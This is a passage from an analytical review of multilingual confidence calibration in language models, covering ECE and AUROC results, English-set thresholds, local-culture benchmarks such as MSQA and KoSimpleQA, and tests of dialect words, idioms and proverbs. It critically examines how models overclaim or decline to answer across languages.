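The results on MMMLU are more mixed. Excluding English, LLaMA3's ECE, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, is about the same in the eight languages that the study treats as high-resource (24%) and the six that it treats as low-resource (23%). The low-resource group does have lower accuracy (36% against 45%) and lower AUROC (61% against 66%), which means that LLaMA3's confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were right. The low-resource group includes Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, which have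 far more text than most of the world's languages, and 14 languages are too few to settle whether ECE rises when a language has less text.

### How a low ECE can hide guessing

LLaMA3's results in Yoruba, which illustrated the measures earlier, have the second-best ECE of the 15 languages but the second-worst AUROC.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 80.4% |
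| LLaMA3, Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Aya, Yoruba | 26.4% | 30.1% | 60.7% |
| LLaMA3, Chinese | 23.1% | 41.9% | 50.6% |

In Yoruba, LLaMA3 and Aya both score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their confidence is about equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. LLaMA3's confidence is low, though, while Aya's averages about 56%, assuming its calibration errors are all overconfidence, as Zhou and colleagues' description suggests. An application could therefore use LLaMA3's confidence, but not Aya's, to warn users that the model is weak in Yoruba. But a developer who reads only the ECE column would conclude that LLaMA3 is nearly as trustworthy in Yoruba as in English.

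*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) shows that a method can have a good ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper tests ways of predicting whether Qwen3 8B answered open questions correctly in six languages. One baseline used only the model's overall accuracy on a training set and ignored the question and the answer. Its ECE was about 4%, but its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of 82% in French but had a worse ECE, at 12%.

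### Answers in the model's own words

People rarely use chatbots to choose a label from A to D, so Zhou and colleagues ran two more tests in which LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. They measured confidence in four ways, including asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 9. Averaged over the four measures, ECE on open factual questions was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages. On maths problems, it was 14.7% and 30.1%. Using only the model's own ratings, ECE on the factual questions was 26.9% in English and 41.1% in other languages.

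So the gap also appears in stated confidence and isn't an artefact of multiple choice. But these tests barely cover low-resource languages. Error was highest in Japanese on the factual questions and in Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, on the maths problems.

### A threshold set in English

It is hard to tell what a 20-point gap in ECE means for users. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to what a user would notice. They studied decision models, which are language models trained further to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. A home assistant might use one to identify the command in a spoken request, and act only if the top option's probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is wrong for Tamil, the assistant does the wrong thing without anyone reading an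 answer first.

Du and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models on a leaderboard in November 2026, all with 26 to 57 billion parameters, on 1,880 English questions and 23,746 matching questions in 13 other languages. The tasks included school subjects, reading, choosing software tools and spotting harmful text. Every model was less accurate in all 13 languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by only 1.8.

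For each model, the researchers then found the lowest threshold at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right, and applied the same threshold to the other languages. The last column of the table shows how many accepted answers were right.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
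| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% among accepted answers doubles the share of errors. Of 1,000 English requests, the application would accept 850 and get about 43 of those wrong. Of 1,000 Tamil requests, it would accept 800 and get 80 wrong. Fewer answers passed the threshold in Tamil because the models' confidence was lower, but it didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. This overconfidence did not carry over from English, where confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of just 0.4 points.

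A higher threshold for Tamil would bring accuracy back to 95%, but only 60% of requests would be accepted. The share is that low because confidence is also worse at ranking answers in Tamil, where AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 89.5% on the same questions in English.

These results are much better than LLaMA3's in Yoruba, as we'd expect from newer and larger models trained specially for the task. But the two studies cover different languages. Du and colleagues' weakest languages are Tamil and Swahili, which both have far more digital text than the 2,191 languages that have almost none.

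### What got lost, and in which models

Averages over many tasks hide large differences. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so confidence tracked accuracy. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On safety tasks, the figures were 4.3 and 1.3, and in Swahili confidence fell by 11.6 points less than accuracy. Accuracy fell by 37 points on one human-translated Swahili test of recognising toxic text. A company that filters abuse in Swahili with a threshold set for English would let through a lot of abuse or block a lot of acceptable text.

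Naming the topic of a text was no harder in other languages than in English, even on human translations, but scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another were 9.8 points lower than in English. This supports the earlier point about levels of understanding, because a model can know what a Tamil text is about and still misjudge what it implies. It's better evidence than comparing raw scores on two different tests, since each task's scores are compared with scores on the same questions in English.

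The choice of model made the biggest difference in Tamil. Most decision models start from one of a few general models. All eight that started from Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A model's rank on the leaderboard, whose public tests are in English, only moderately predicted its accuracy across the 14 languages. Jeffan-31B-1710, ranked 17th, came first in Du and colleagues' own evaluation, and its confidence fell almost exactly as much as its accuracy. So a model's confidence can fall in step with its accuracy, and someone buying a model for Tamil speakers could do much better than the top-ranked one.

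### Who translated the questions

A parallel test depends on good translations, and researchers increasingly use language models to produce them. Du and colleagues used them to translate 21% of their non-English questions. On those questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points relative to English and confidence fell by 0.7. On the questions that people had translated or written, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2.

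That comparison isn't fair, because the two sets cover different tasks and languages. So the researchers ran a paired test. They took questions from Belebele and from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and gave all 25 models three versions of each.

| Test | English original | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
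| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The effect was greatest where the models were weakest. For Tamil, the loss on Belebele was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. Overconfidence was also lower on the language model's translation. A Tamil test made by translating English questions with a language model could therefore understate both the loss and the overconfidence.

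Du and colleagues suggest that language models translate closely, so their translations stay English-like and are easy for other models. That seems likely, but human translators may also have made mistakes that left some questions impossible to answer, in which case the human version would overstate the gap. Having Tamil speakers answer both versions would test this, but the study didn't do so.

The choice of machine translator also matters. On questions that the original benchmark authors had translated by machine, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, more than on human translations. Some of those machine translations may be bad. So machine translation is not a reliable sign that a test is too easy or too hard. Even an excellent human translation contains only questions that an English-speaking examiner thought worth asking, which is why some researchers prefer questions originally written in the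 language being tested.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Low confidence can also be used to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Hossen and colleagues simulated such a system in their October 2026 study, with small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and larger ones of 3 to 4 billion. How well low confidence identified the errors that the larger model would fix depended on the task. On an AUROC-style measure, it scored 70.5% for naming topics, 61.2% for reading comprehension and 51.0% for the hard test of knowledge and reasoning. When the system passed on half of all questions, choosing them by confidence was 2.5 to 5.6 points better than choosing at random for topics, and 1.4 to 4.7 points better for reading. On the hard test, two of the three model families gained nothing.

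Among the small models, Llama 3.2 was wrong on 85% of all questions in the hard test and on 86% of the fifth in which it was most confident, so its confidence carried essentially no information about whether it was right. Qwen3 did somewhat better, with errors on 79% of all questions and 63% of its most confident fifth, but a system that accepted those answers because of their high confidence would still be wrong most of the time.

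When a system used one confidence threshold for all languages, English speakers were disadvantaged more often than speakers of the weaker languages. When half of all questions went to the larger model, the share was 44% for English and 51% to 53% for Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. English accuracy was 1.35 points lower than it would have been with equal quotas, while accuracy in the other three languages was higher by about half a point or less. The small models were less confident in those three languages, so more of the questions in them went to the larger model.

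This is consistent with the Tamil result. In both studies, confidence generally fell in the weaker languages. That drop is enough to send some extra questions to the larger model, but it may not be enough to keep the error rate among accepted answers constant. Accuracy also remained unequal across languages despite the larger model's help. With one threshold for all languages, the system answered 61% of English questions correctly and 48% of Urdu ones. The pattern varied too, with Bangla receiving the least help in three of the nine combinations of task and model family.

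### Are the questions just harder?

All of this might have little to do with language itself. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The confidence the models stated, as a number, averaged 88% across all tests, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

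To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. They took the real probability from US life tables. The models' confidence rose as the allowed error grew, but by less than the real probability did. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34% and the real probability was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%.

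Asking the same questions in every language doesn't remove this effect, because a question in Tamil is still harder for the model than the same question in English. If confidence always moves about half as far as accuracy, then accuracy will fall more than confidence in any language that is harder for the model, even if the model has no problem specific to that language in judging its own answers. Du and colleagues' figures fit this explanation quite well. In 12 of their 13 languages, confidence fell by roughly a third to two thirds as much as accuracy, whether accuracy fell by 2 points or 8.

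Other results don't fit the hard-easy effect. LLaMA3 was near chance in both Yoruba and Chinese, so the exam was about equally hard for it in both, yet its confidence was low in one and far too high in the other. It was also underconfident in other languages, which is the opposite of what the effect predicts. In Du and colleagues' reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 4 points in both Tamil and Swahili, and the drop in confidence was within a point of that. Decision models that shared a starting model lost similar amounts of accuracy, but their confidence tracked that loss to different degrees, which suggests that later training matters as well as difficulty.

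Difficulty probably explains a good part of the lag in the newer decision models, but much less of LLaMA3's behaviour. Michael and colleagues asked all their questions in English and used stated confidence, so applying their result to output probabilities in Tamil is an inference. None of these studies compares a model's confidence on sets of Tamil and English questions that it gets right equally often, which would test the explanation directly.

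In the life-expectancy task, overconfidence grew with difficulty more than four times as steeply in ordinary chat models as in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the same holds across languages, newer reasoning models should lose less of their calibration in Tamil or Swahili than chat models do.

### What a multiple-choice answer leaves out

A model that understands nothing of the questions in Yoruba will still get about one in four right by guessing. No confidence score can separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones, so AUROC drifts towards 50%. The low AUROC in languages where the model is weak therefore partly reflects low accuracy rather than a separate failure to recognise errors.

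Individual answers also don't reliably show whether a model understood the question. It may read a Swahili law question perfectly but get it wrong because it doesn't know the law, or get it right because it recognised a name and remembered the fact from English. Sometimes the format is the more likely cause of a low score. LLaMA3 scored 23% in Chinese, which is worse than guessing, even though there is an enormous amount of Chinese text and Aya scored 52% on the same questions.

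The tests also give a model no way to indicate that it can't read the question. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 responses that contained hedges such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They called these responses promising but had not planned a way to score them. Excluding them was sound practice for a study with a fixed plan, but they might have been the most useful responses to a Tamil speaker.

Two 2026 studies of the reasoning that models write before they answer point in different directions. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, measures of their uncertainty worked about as well as in high-resource languages. The researchers infer that the models largely understood the questions and that their difficulty was writing the reasoning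 in a language they handle poorly. That doesn't quite follow, because a model could misunderstand a question, be rightly unsure of its answer, and still score well on such a measure.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, gave four models school-level maths problems in ten languages and had another model judge whether each wrong answer came from misreading the question. The judge attributed 358 of Qwen3-4B's 433 errors (83%) to misreading, and 59 of the 142 errors by the much larger gpt-oss-120b (42%). Misreading is more likely to cause an error in a word problem than in many multiple-choice questions, since one misread phrase can change the calculation. The judge may also have counted some ordinary slips as misreadings.

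In one Swahili problem, a family adopts 7 kittens while its two cats have litters at home. One cat has 12 kittens and the other has three times the number adopted, so the total is 40. Instead, gpt-oss-20b multiplied 12 by three and answered 55. In its reasoning, it was unsure whether one phrase meant "to bring home" or "to drive home", and whether the 7 animals were kittens or adult cats. Its final answer gave the wrong sum without mentioning this uncertainty. Kang and Kim found that final answers often left out such doubts, and users typically see only the final answer. A multiple-choice test would have recorded a wrong label and a probability, but not which words the model was uncertain about.

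## Tests drawn from local culture, dialects, idioms and proverbs

Testing what a model knows of life in Malaysia requires new questions written from Malaysian sources instead of a translated English exam. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of 11 languages write questions in this way, using national libraries, legal databases, dictionaries and folklore websites. One Malay question is how many times mourners at a funeral among the Murut, a people of northern Borneo, strike the gong at the end for a man and how many times for a woman.

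On a translated exam, a model can often recall the answer from English text and needs only enough Malay to recognise the question. This seldom works on tests drawn from local culture. The researchers searched for direct English evidence for their 913 non-English questions and found it for 43.

Local questions can also reverse the order of models. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, collected 938 short questions about Korean history, geography, television and so on, and tested seven families of open models. On SimpleQA, an English test in the same format, Llama 3.1-70B scored highest among the largest models of each family and HCX SEED-14B scored lowest. On the Korean questions, HCX came first with twice Llama's score. (HCX is made by Naver, where several of the researchers work.)

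A wrong answer on these tests may mean that the model doesn't know the fact, doesn't understand the language, or both. In one check, Chen and colleagues translated the questions into English, and the score rose only from 21.1 to 25.5, so missing facts were probably the main problem. Language mattered more for Llama 3.1-70B on the Korean questions, where it got 16% right in Korean and 27% right when the same questions were in English.

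### Stated confidence in 11 languages

The 1,064 questions in MSQA are in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Each has one short answer that doesn't change over time. The largest group is about history, and 220 are about language, including idioms, proverbs, puns and words with no equivalent in other languages.

The researchers told each model to answer in the language of the question and to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt described the model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which may have raised its confidence, but also included an instruction not to overstate what it knew. Even so, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.1% for GPT-5.2 at its high setting, 39.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro,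 56.8% for Doubao 2.0 Lite, 58.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 68.2% for Qwen3-Next.

Gemini's ECE is surprisingly high. It answered 67.9% of the questions correctly in the main test, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 32.1%. The confidence test may have used harder questions. In another side experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 18.5%, less than half its result in the main test. The ECE values may therefore overstate miscalibration on the benchmark as a whole.

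Chen and colleagues also asked some questions up to 32 times. The gap between the share of questions that a model got right at least once and the share that it got right every time widened as the number of attempts grew. Some widening is inevitable with more attempts, but the gap does show that the models often gave different answers to the same question. Someone who asks only once sees one fluent answer and can't tell that the next might be different.

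### Models that were free to decline

The main test let models answer in their own words, including by saying they didn't know, and didn't ask for a confidence score. It therefore shows better than a multiple-choice exam whether models admit ignorance unprompted. The table shows five of the 21 models. The last column also includes vague or incomplete replies that contained no definite error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer |
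|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were wrong on nearly half the questions and almost never declined to answer. The two Claude models declined much more often, so overclaiming on this scale is avoidable. But declining more often also means losing some right answers. Opus 4.7's share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower than Opus 4.6's, and its share of right answers was 8.6 points lower.

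Chen and colleagues rank models by a score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Opus 4.7 came seventh of 21 models, below Opus 4.6, although it gave the fewest wrong answers. A health worker who would act on a wrong answer might well prefer Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7's scores also varied widely across languages, with 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. The researchers present this as a collapse in cultural coverage. Opus 4.7 may instead have declined to answer more often, because Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and a newer version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. If Opus 4.7 was as accurate on the Chinese questions it attempted as it was overall, it attempted only about one in ten. The model would then be underclaiming, and Chinese and Thai speakers would miss answers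 it could have given them.

### The same questions in Korean and English

Ko and colleagues used a simpler prompt, in Korean, that asked for the most suitable answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They calculated ECE only over questions that the model attempted. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is not in their paper. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

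| Model | Right, of those attempted | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 33.6% | 61.5% | 95% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% | 70.0% | 98% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B | 28.1% | 64.1% | 92% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.4% | 68.4% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.7% | 71.4% | 87% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.6% | 81.9% | 93% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 6.6% | 92.2% | 99% |

The researchers observe that models with more correct answers tend to be better calibrated, and they count this in favour of models trained mainly on Korean. But the better calibration may only reflect higher accuracy. As the last column shows, every model's confidence was close to the top of the scale, whether it got a third of its answers right or a fifteenth. When confidence stays that high, ECE falls as accuracy rises, so HCX's better ECE needn't mean that it is better at recognising its own errors. An AUROC, which measures whether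 right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, would help to settle this.

Translating the questions into English changed the models' behaviour more than their knowledge. (The researchers translated by machine, and people checked the result once.)

| Model | Language | Right | Wrong | Declined | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | Korean | 15.6% | 84.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | English | 27.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% | 29.8% |
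| HCX SEED-14B | Korean | 31.6% | 62.3% | 6.1% | 61.5% |
| HCX SEED-14B | English | 8.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | Korean | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | English | 27.6% | 72.3% | 0.1% | 62.3% |

Llama declined to answer two in five questions in English, but in Korean, where it knows less, it answered almost every question and was wrong 84% of the time. HCX also declined far more in English, its weaker language. Both models declined more in English whether or not they were good at it, which suggests they weren't declining because they recognised their own limits. They likely declined more in English because developers taught them to say "I don't know" mostly with English examples, though Ko and colleagues list several other possible causes, including differences in the original training text. Gemma hardly ever declined in either language.

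The researchers were strict about what counts as declining to answer. When asked who was the first non-Italian to win the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), one model replied that it was difficult to say because there were no clear records. The researchers marked this as wrong because the records exist and the model's excuse was made up. That seems right, because the reply would lead a reader to stop looking. They also marked wrong guesses as wrong even when the model said it was unsure, so the "wrong" column doesn't distinguish confident errors from hedged ones.

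Letting a model reason at length before answering had mixed effects. Average ECE fell for most of the models tested, including by 13 points for Qwen 3-8B. Qwen's accuracy rose by less than 3 points, so its confidence must have dropped, but it was still about 85% confident in answers that were right 8% of the time. For EXAONE 4.0-32B, ECE rose by 9 points. In English, reasoning cut the share of questions HCX declined to answer from 44.9% to 0.6%, while its right answers rose by 7 points and its wrong answers by 37.

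### Questions that models had already failed

These error figures look far worse than those from translated exams, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Ko and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four commercial models got it wrong. Chen and colleagues encouraged their writers to try questions on commercial models first. They then tested every question on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewed those that the models answered correctly too often.

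This filtering can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If the researchers then discard 800 of those 900 as too easy, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain, so the model's accuracy falls to 50% while its confidence stays at 90%. The actual filter was weaker, and most of the models tested weren't used for filtering. But closely related models tend to fail on the same questions, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are closely related to two of the models used for filtering.

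Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. One example that Chen and colleagues published asks when Brazil was raised to the rank of a united kingdom. The printed answer is 1916, but the correct year is 1815, so a model that confidently gave the right year would be marked as confidently wrong. Another question, at least in its abridged form, asks for the Brazilian idiom that expresses anger, although there is more than one. The team reviewed its questions in several rounds, so such cases may be rare, but they would tend to appear among the confident wrong answers that the study counts as overconfidence.

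The most reliable results compare models or languages on the same questions. The way questions were selected could explain much of the difference between an expected calibration error of 70% on one of these tests and 20% on a translated exam, but it can't easily explain why Llama declined 40% of a set of questions in English and almost none of the same questions in Korean.

### A dictionary of the Mainz dialect

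The dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, has fewer speakers each decade and is mostly spoken, unlike Korean, Malay and Thai, which have standard written forms and plenty of text. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) scanned a 1966 dictionary and extracted 2,351 words with their meanings in Standard German. Some of the words are opaque, such as "Schimmes" (hunger), and others are misleading, such as "Aaweiderworschd", which sounds like "worker's sausage" but means a pickled cucumber.

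They asked 12 open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters to define 1,851 of the words. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.27% right, and the average was 4.24%. On words from an English dictionary, Llama got 91.69% right and the average was 86.89%. The models did even worse when given a meaning and asked for the dialect word, getting at most 1.51% right. Answers on that task had to match the expected spelling exactly, which is harsh for a dialect whose speakers spell its name in two ways.

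Llama 3.3 70B also judged whether each definition was right. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all 50 rejections and 92% of the 50 acceptances, so the true scores are probably a little lower still. The comparison with English is less secure, because a dialect dictionary collects words that outsiders don't know, while the English list presumably includes many ordinary ones. Standard German words would have made a closer comparison. It would also help to know how many of these words people in Mainz still recognise, sixty years after the dictionary came out.

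The main finding, that the models understood very few of the words, still holds. But the test doesn't show whether they would have claimed to understand them. The prompt required exactly one short definition, with no additional information and no alternative meanings. A model that replied "I don't know this word" would have disobeyed the instruction and scored zero, the same as for a wrong definition. The judge rejected about 1,735 of Llama 3.3 70B's definitions, and we can't tell how many the model would have withheld if it had been allowed to.

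Results from other tests don't settle the question either. When allowed to decline, the closely related Llama 3.1-70B declined two fifths of the Korean questions asked in English and almost none of those asked in Korean. It might have declined many of the Mainz words or almost none.

Forced answers still matter in practice because developers write prompts like this one. A dictionary app that tells its model to return only one short definition would give its users about 15 wrong definitions for every right one. The overclaiming would be due to the app as much as to the model, because the developer's prompt leaves the model no room to express doubt.

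### What it takes to know an idiom

Idioms allow a finer test of dialect, because a model that knows the standard language can read every word of an idiom and still misunderstand it. The Quebec idiom "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire", and people use it to tell someone to brace themselves for what is about to happen. The example comes from *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), which tested 111 models on idioms from Quebec and from France.

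Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, separated models' memory for the words of an idiom from their grasp of its meaning. They built MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Chafik and colleagues, whose proverb collection *WISDOM* was mentioned earlier, tested models' explanations of proverbs and their ability to find a matching proverb in another language. The table uses the Quebec idiom to show which ability each kind of test measures.

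| Ability | Example | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the phrase | Ending "attache ta tuque avec de la…" with "broche" | Kim and colleagues |
| Giving the literal sense | "Fasten your woolly hat with wire" | None of these directly |
| Recognising the meaning | Choosing "brace yourself" from a list | Beauchemin and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| Explaining the meaning | Writing that something rough is coming and one should prepare | Bui and colleagues, for single words; Chafik and colleagues, for proverbs |
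| Finding an equivalent | "Attache ta ceinture" (fasten your seatbelt), as people say in France | Chafik and colleagues, for proverbs |
| Using it aptly | Saying it to a friend before a bumpy ride, but not in a letter to a judge | Kim and colleagues, in part |

A model can have any of these abilities without the next, so the claim "I know that idiom" could be true of one ability and false of another.

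### Recognising idioms from Quebec

Beauchemin and colleagues tested language models on 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France, mostly taken from dictionaries. For each expression, the model had to choose the right definition from ten and reply only with its number. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the wrong definitions.

Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the idioms from France, 10 did significantly better on those from Quebec, and 28 showed no significant difference. The gap was small for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 95.4% on Quebec idioms and 99.0% on those from France. The gap was much wider for mid-range models such as Aya Expanse 32B, which scored 53.9% on Quebec idioms and 81.5% on those from France.

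The two sets contain different idioms, and the researchers have not yet tested people on them, so part of the gap could come from harder idioms in the Quebec set. The high scores may also be too high, because models may have read much of the source material online during training, and because a definition written by a person may stand out among nine written by a language model. Both problems would affect the two sets in much the same way, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the difference between them.

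The researchers also report that many models did worse than random guessing on Quebec idioms, and they suggest that training on the French of France had actively misled the models. But the lowest scores don't show much about dialect, because they probably come from replies in the wrong format. Aya Expanse 8B seems to be listed twice under slightly different names, scoring 0% on the idioms from France under one name and 67% under the other. Random guessing would score about 10%, so a score of zero on nearly 5,000 questions almost certainly means that the model failed to reply in the required form.

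Even a perfect score would not cover the last row of the table. The researchers give the example of "lâcher son fou", which means to let loose and have fun. A model could choose the right definition and still use the phrase where it is inappropriate, such as in a business meeting. In Quebec this matters especially for the *sacres*, swear words taken from the Church, whose effect depends heavily on who is present.

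### Remembering an idiom and understanding it

Kim and colleagues used two tests. In the first, the model had to supply the missing last word of an idiom. In the second, it had to choose the idiom's meaning from five options, two of which resembled the literal wording and two of which resembled the true meaning. Each question appeared three times with the options in a different order, and the model got credit only if it was right every time. A model guessing independently each time would get credit for about one question in 125, so this scoring removes most lucky guesses.

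GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 91% of English and Chinese idioms and 88% of German ones, but only 72% or 73% of those in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Its recall of the phrases fell more steeply, from 67% in English to 26% in Korean. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

The ability to complete an idiom was fairly loosely linked to the ability to understand it. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 83% of the Korean idioms it could complete and 73% of those it couldn't. Kim and colleagues infer that models combine memory with reasoning from the parts of the phrase. They also found that models did better on idioms whose meaning the same models rated as easier to work out from the words. Another possible explanation for the 73% is that a model's training data includes an idiom's definition but too few uses of the idiom for the model to complete it.

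Quoting an idiom correctly is weak evidence that a model understands what it means. A model that completes a Korean idiom fluently looks like a native speaker, but it gets the meaning wrong one time in six.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to confidence. Models wrote example sentences for Korean and Turkish idioms that they had repeatedly misunderstood. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 3 how well each sentence conveyed the idiom's meaning, and human annotators rated the sentences too. When GPT-4o was given the correct meaning, its ratings agreed well with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.74). Without the meaning, the correlation was only 0.12.

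So asking a second model to check whether an idiom makes sense adds little if that model doesn't know the idiom either. The same may apply when a model checks itself. On the "second-order" account described earlier, a model forms its stated confidence by evaluating its own answer. If it evaluates idioms as badly as GPT-4o did here, its confidence about an unfamiliar idiom must be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. This is an extrapolation, since GPT-4o rated other models' sentences and never gave its confidence in those ratings.

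### Explaining proverbs

Multiple-choice tests include the right answer among the options. Chafik and colleagues instead asked models to explain 310 proverbs from scratch, which is closer to what someone wants when they come across a proverb in a text. Native speakers rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.79, GPT-5.4 0.70, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.64 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.55. Three small open models scored between 0.24 and 0.31. The small models often went off topic or just repeated the proverb in its original language, which a reader would notice. The larger models' mistakes were more often missing cultural details, which a reader would probably overlook.

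The models scored much lower on two further tasks, though both scores probably understate what they understood. The first task was to place each proverb in one of 20 categories, such as friendship or ethics. Gemini did best, agreeing with the annotators 35% of the time, but many proverbs could reasonably go in several categories. The second task was to supply a proverb from another language with the same lesson. The best model produced the expected proverb 1.4% of the time, but the measure accepted only one proverb, word for word, and a language may have several with the same lesson.

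The study also shows why researchers who measure confidence tend to choose short factual questions. Measuring calibration requires deciding which answers are right, and a program can do that when the answer is a year or a name. The automatic measures failed on explanations of proverbs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.87 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.83 on BERTScore, which estimates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, but native speakers scored them 0.79 and 0.25. A study of confidence that relied on BERTScore would treat the two models' explanations as almost equally good.

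Explanations can also be partly right. If speakers rate an explanation at 0.6, it isn't obvious whether 80% confidence in it was too high. A test could have the model predict the rating a native speaker would give, or ask for its confidence at each level separately, such as the literal wording and the lesson. The *WISDOM* annotators recorded the original wording and the lesson separately, so the collection could support the second kind of test.

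### Which studies measured confidence

| Study | Material | Could the model decline? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Local facts in 11 languages, including some idioms and proverbs | Yes, in the main test | Stated, 0 to 100 |
| Ko and colleagues | Facts about Korea | Yes | Stated, 0 to 100 |
| Bui and colleagues | Mainz dialect words | No, one definition required | Not measured |
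| Beauchemin and colleagues | Idioms of Quebec and France | No, one of ten options | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Idioms in six languages | No, one of five options | Not measured |
| Chafik and colleagues | Proverbs in 30 varieties | Hardly, one sentence with no filler | Not measured |

The two studies that measured confidence used languages with a lot of text. The studies of dialects, idioms and proverbs measure how often models are wrong, but not whether the models would have reported low confidence in those answers. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this, since their questions include idioms and proverbs, but they report ECE only for all the questions together. Accuracy on the language questions was not especially low (GPT-5.5 scored 60.7 on them and 55.6 overall), so a model's confidence there might be less inflated than the overall figures suggest.

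The view that models overstate their understanding of dialects and proverbs is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Most models stated very high confidence whatever their accuracy, and few declined to answer even when they had the option. But LLaMA3's confidence did fall in Yoruba, where it could barely answer the questions, so models may lose confidence when a text is unfamiliar enough.

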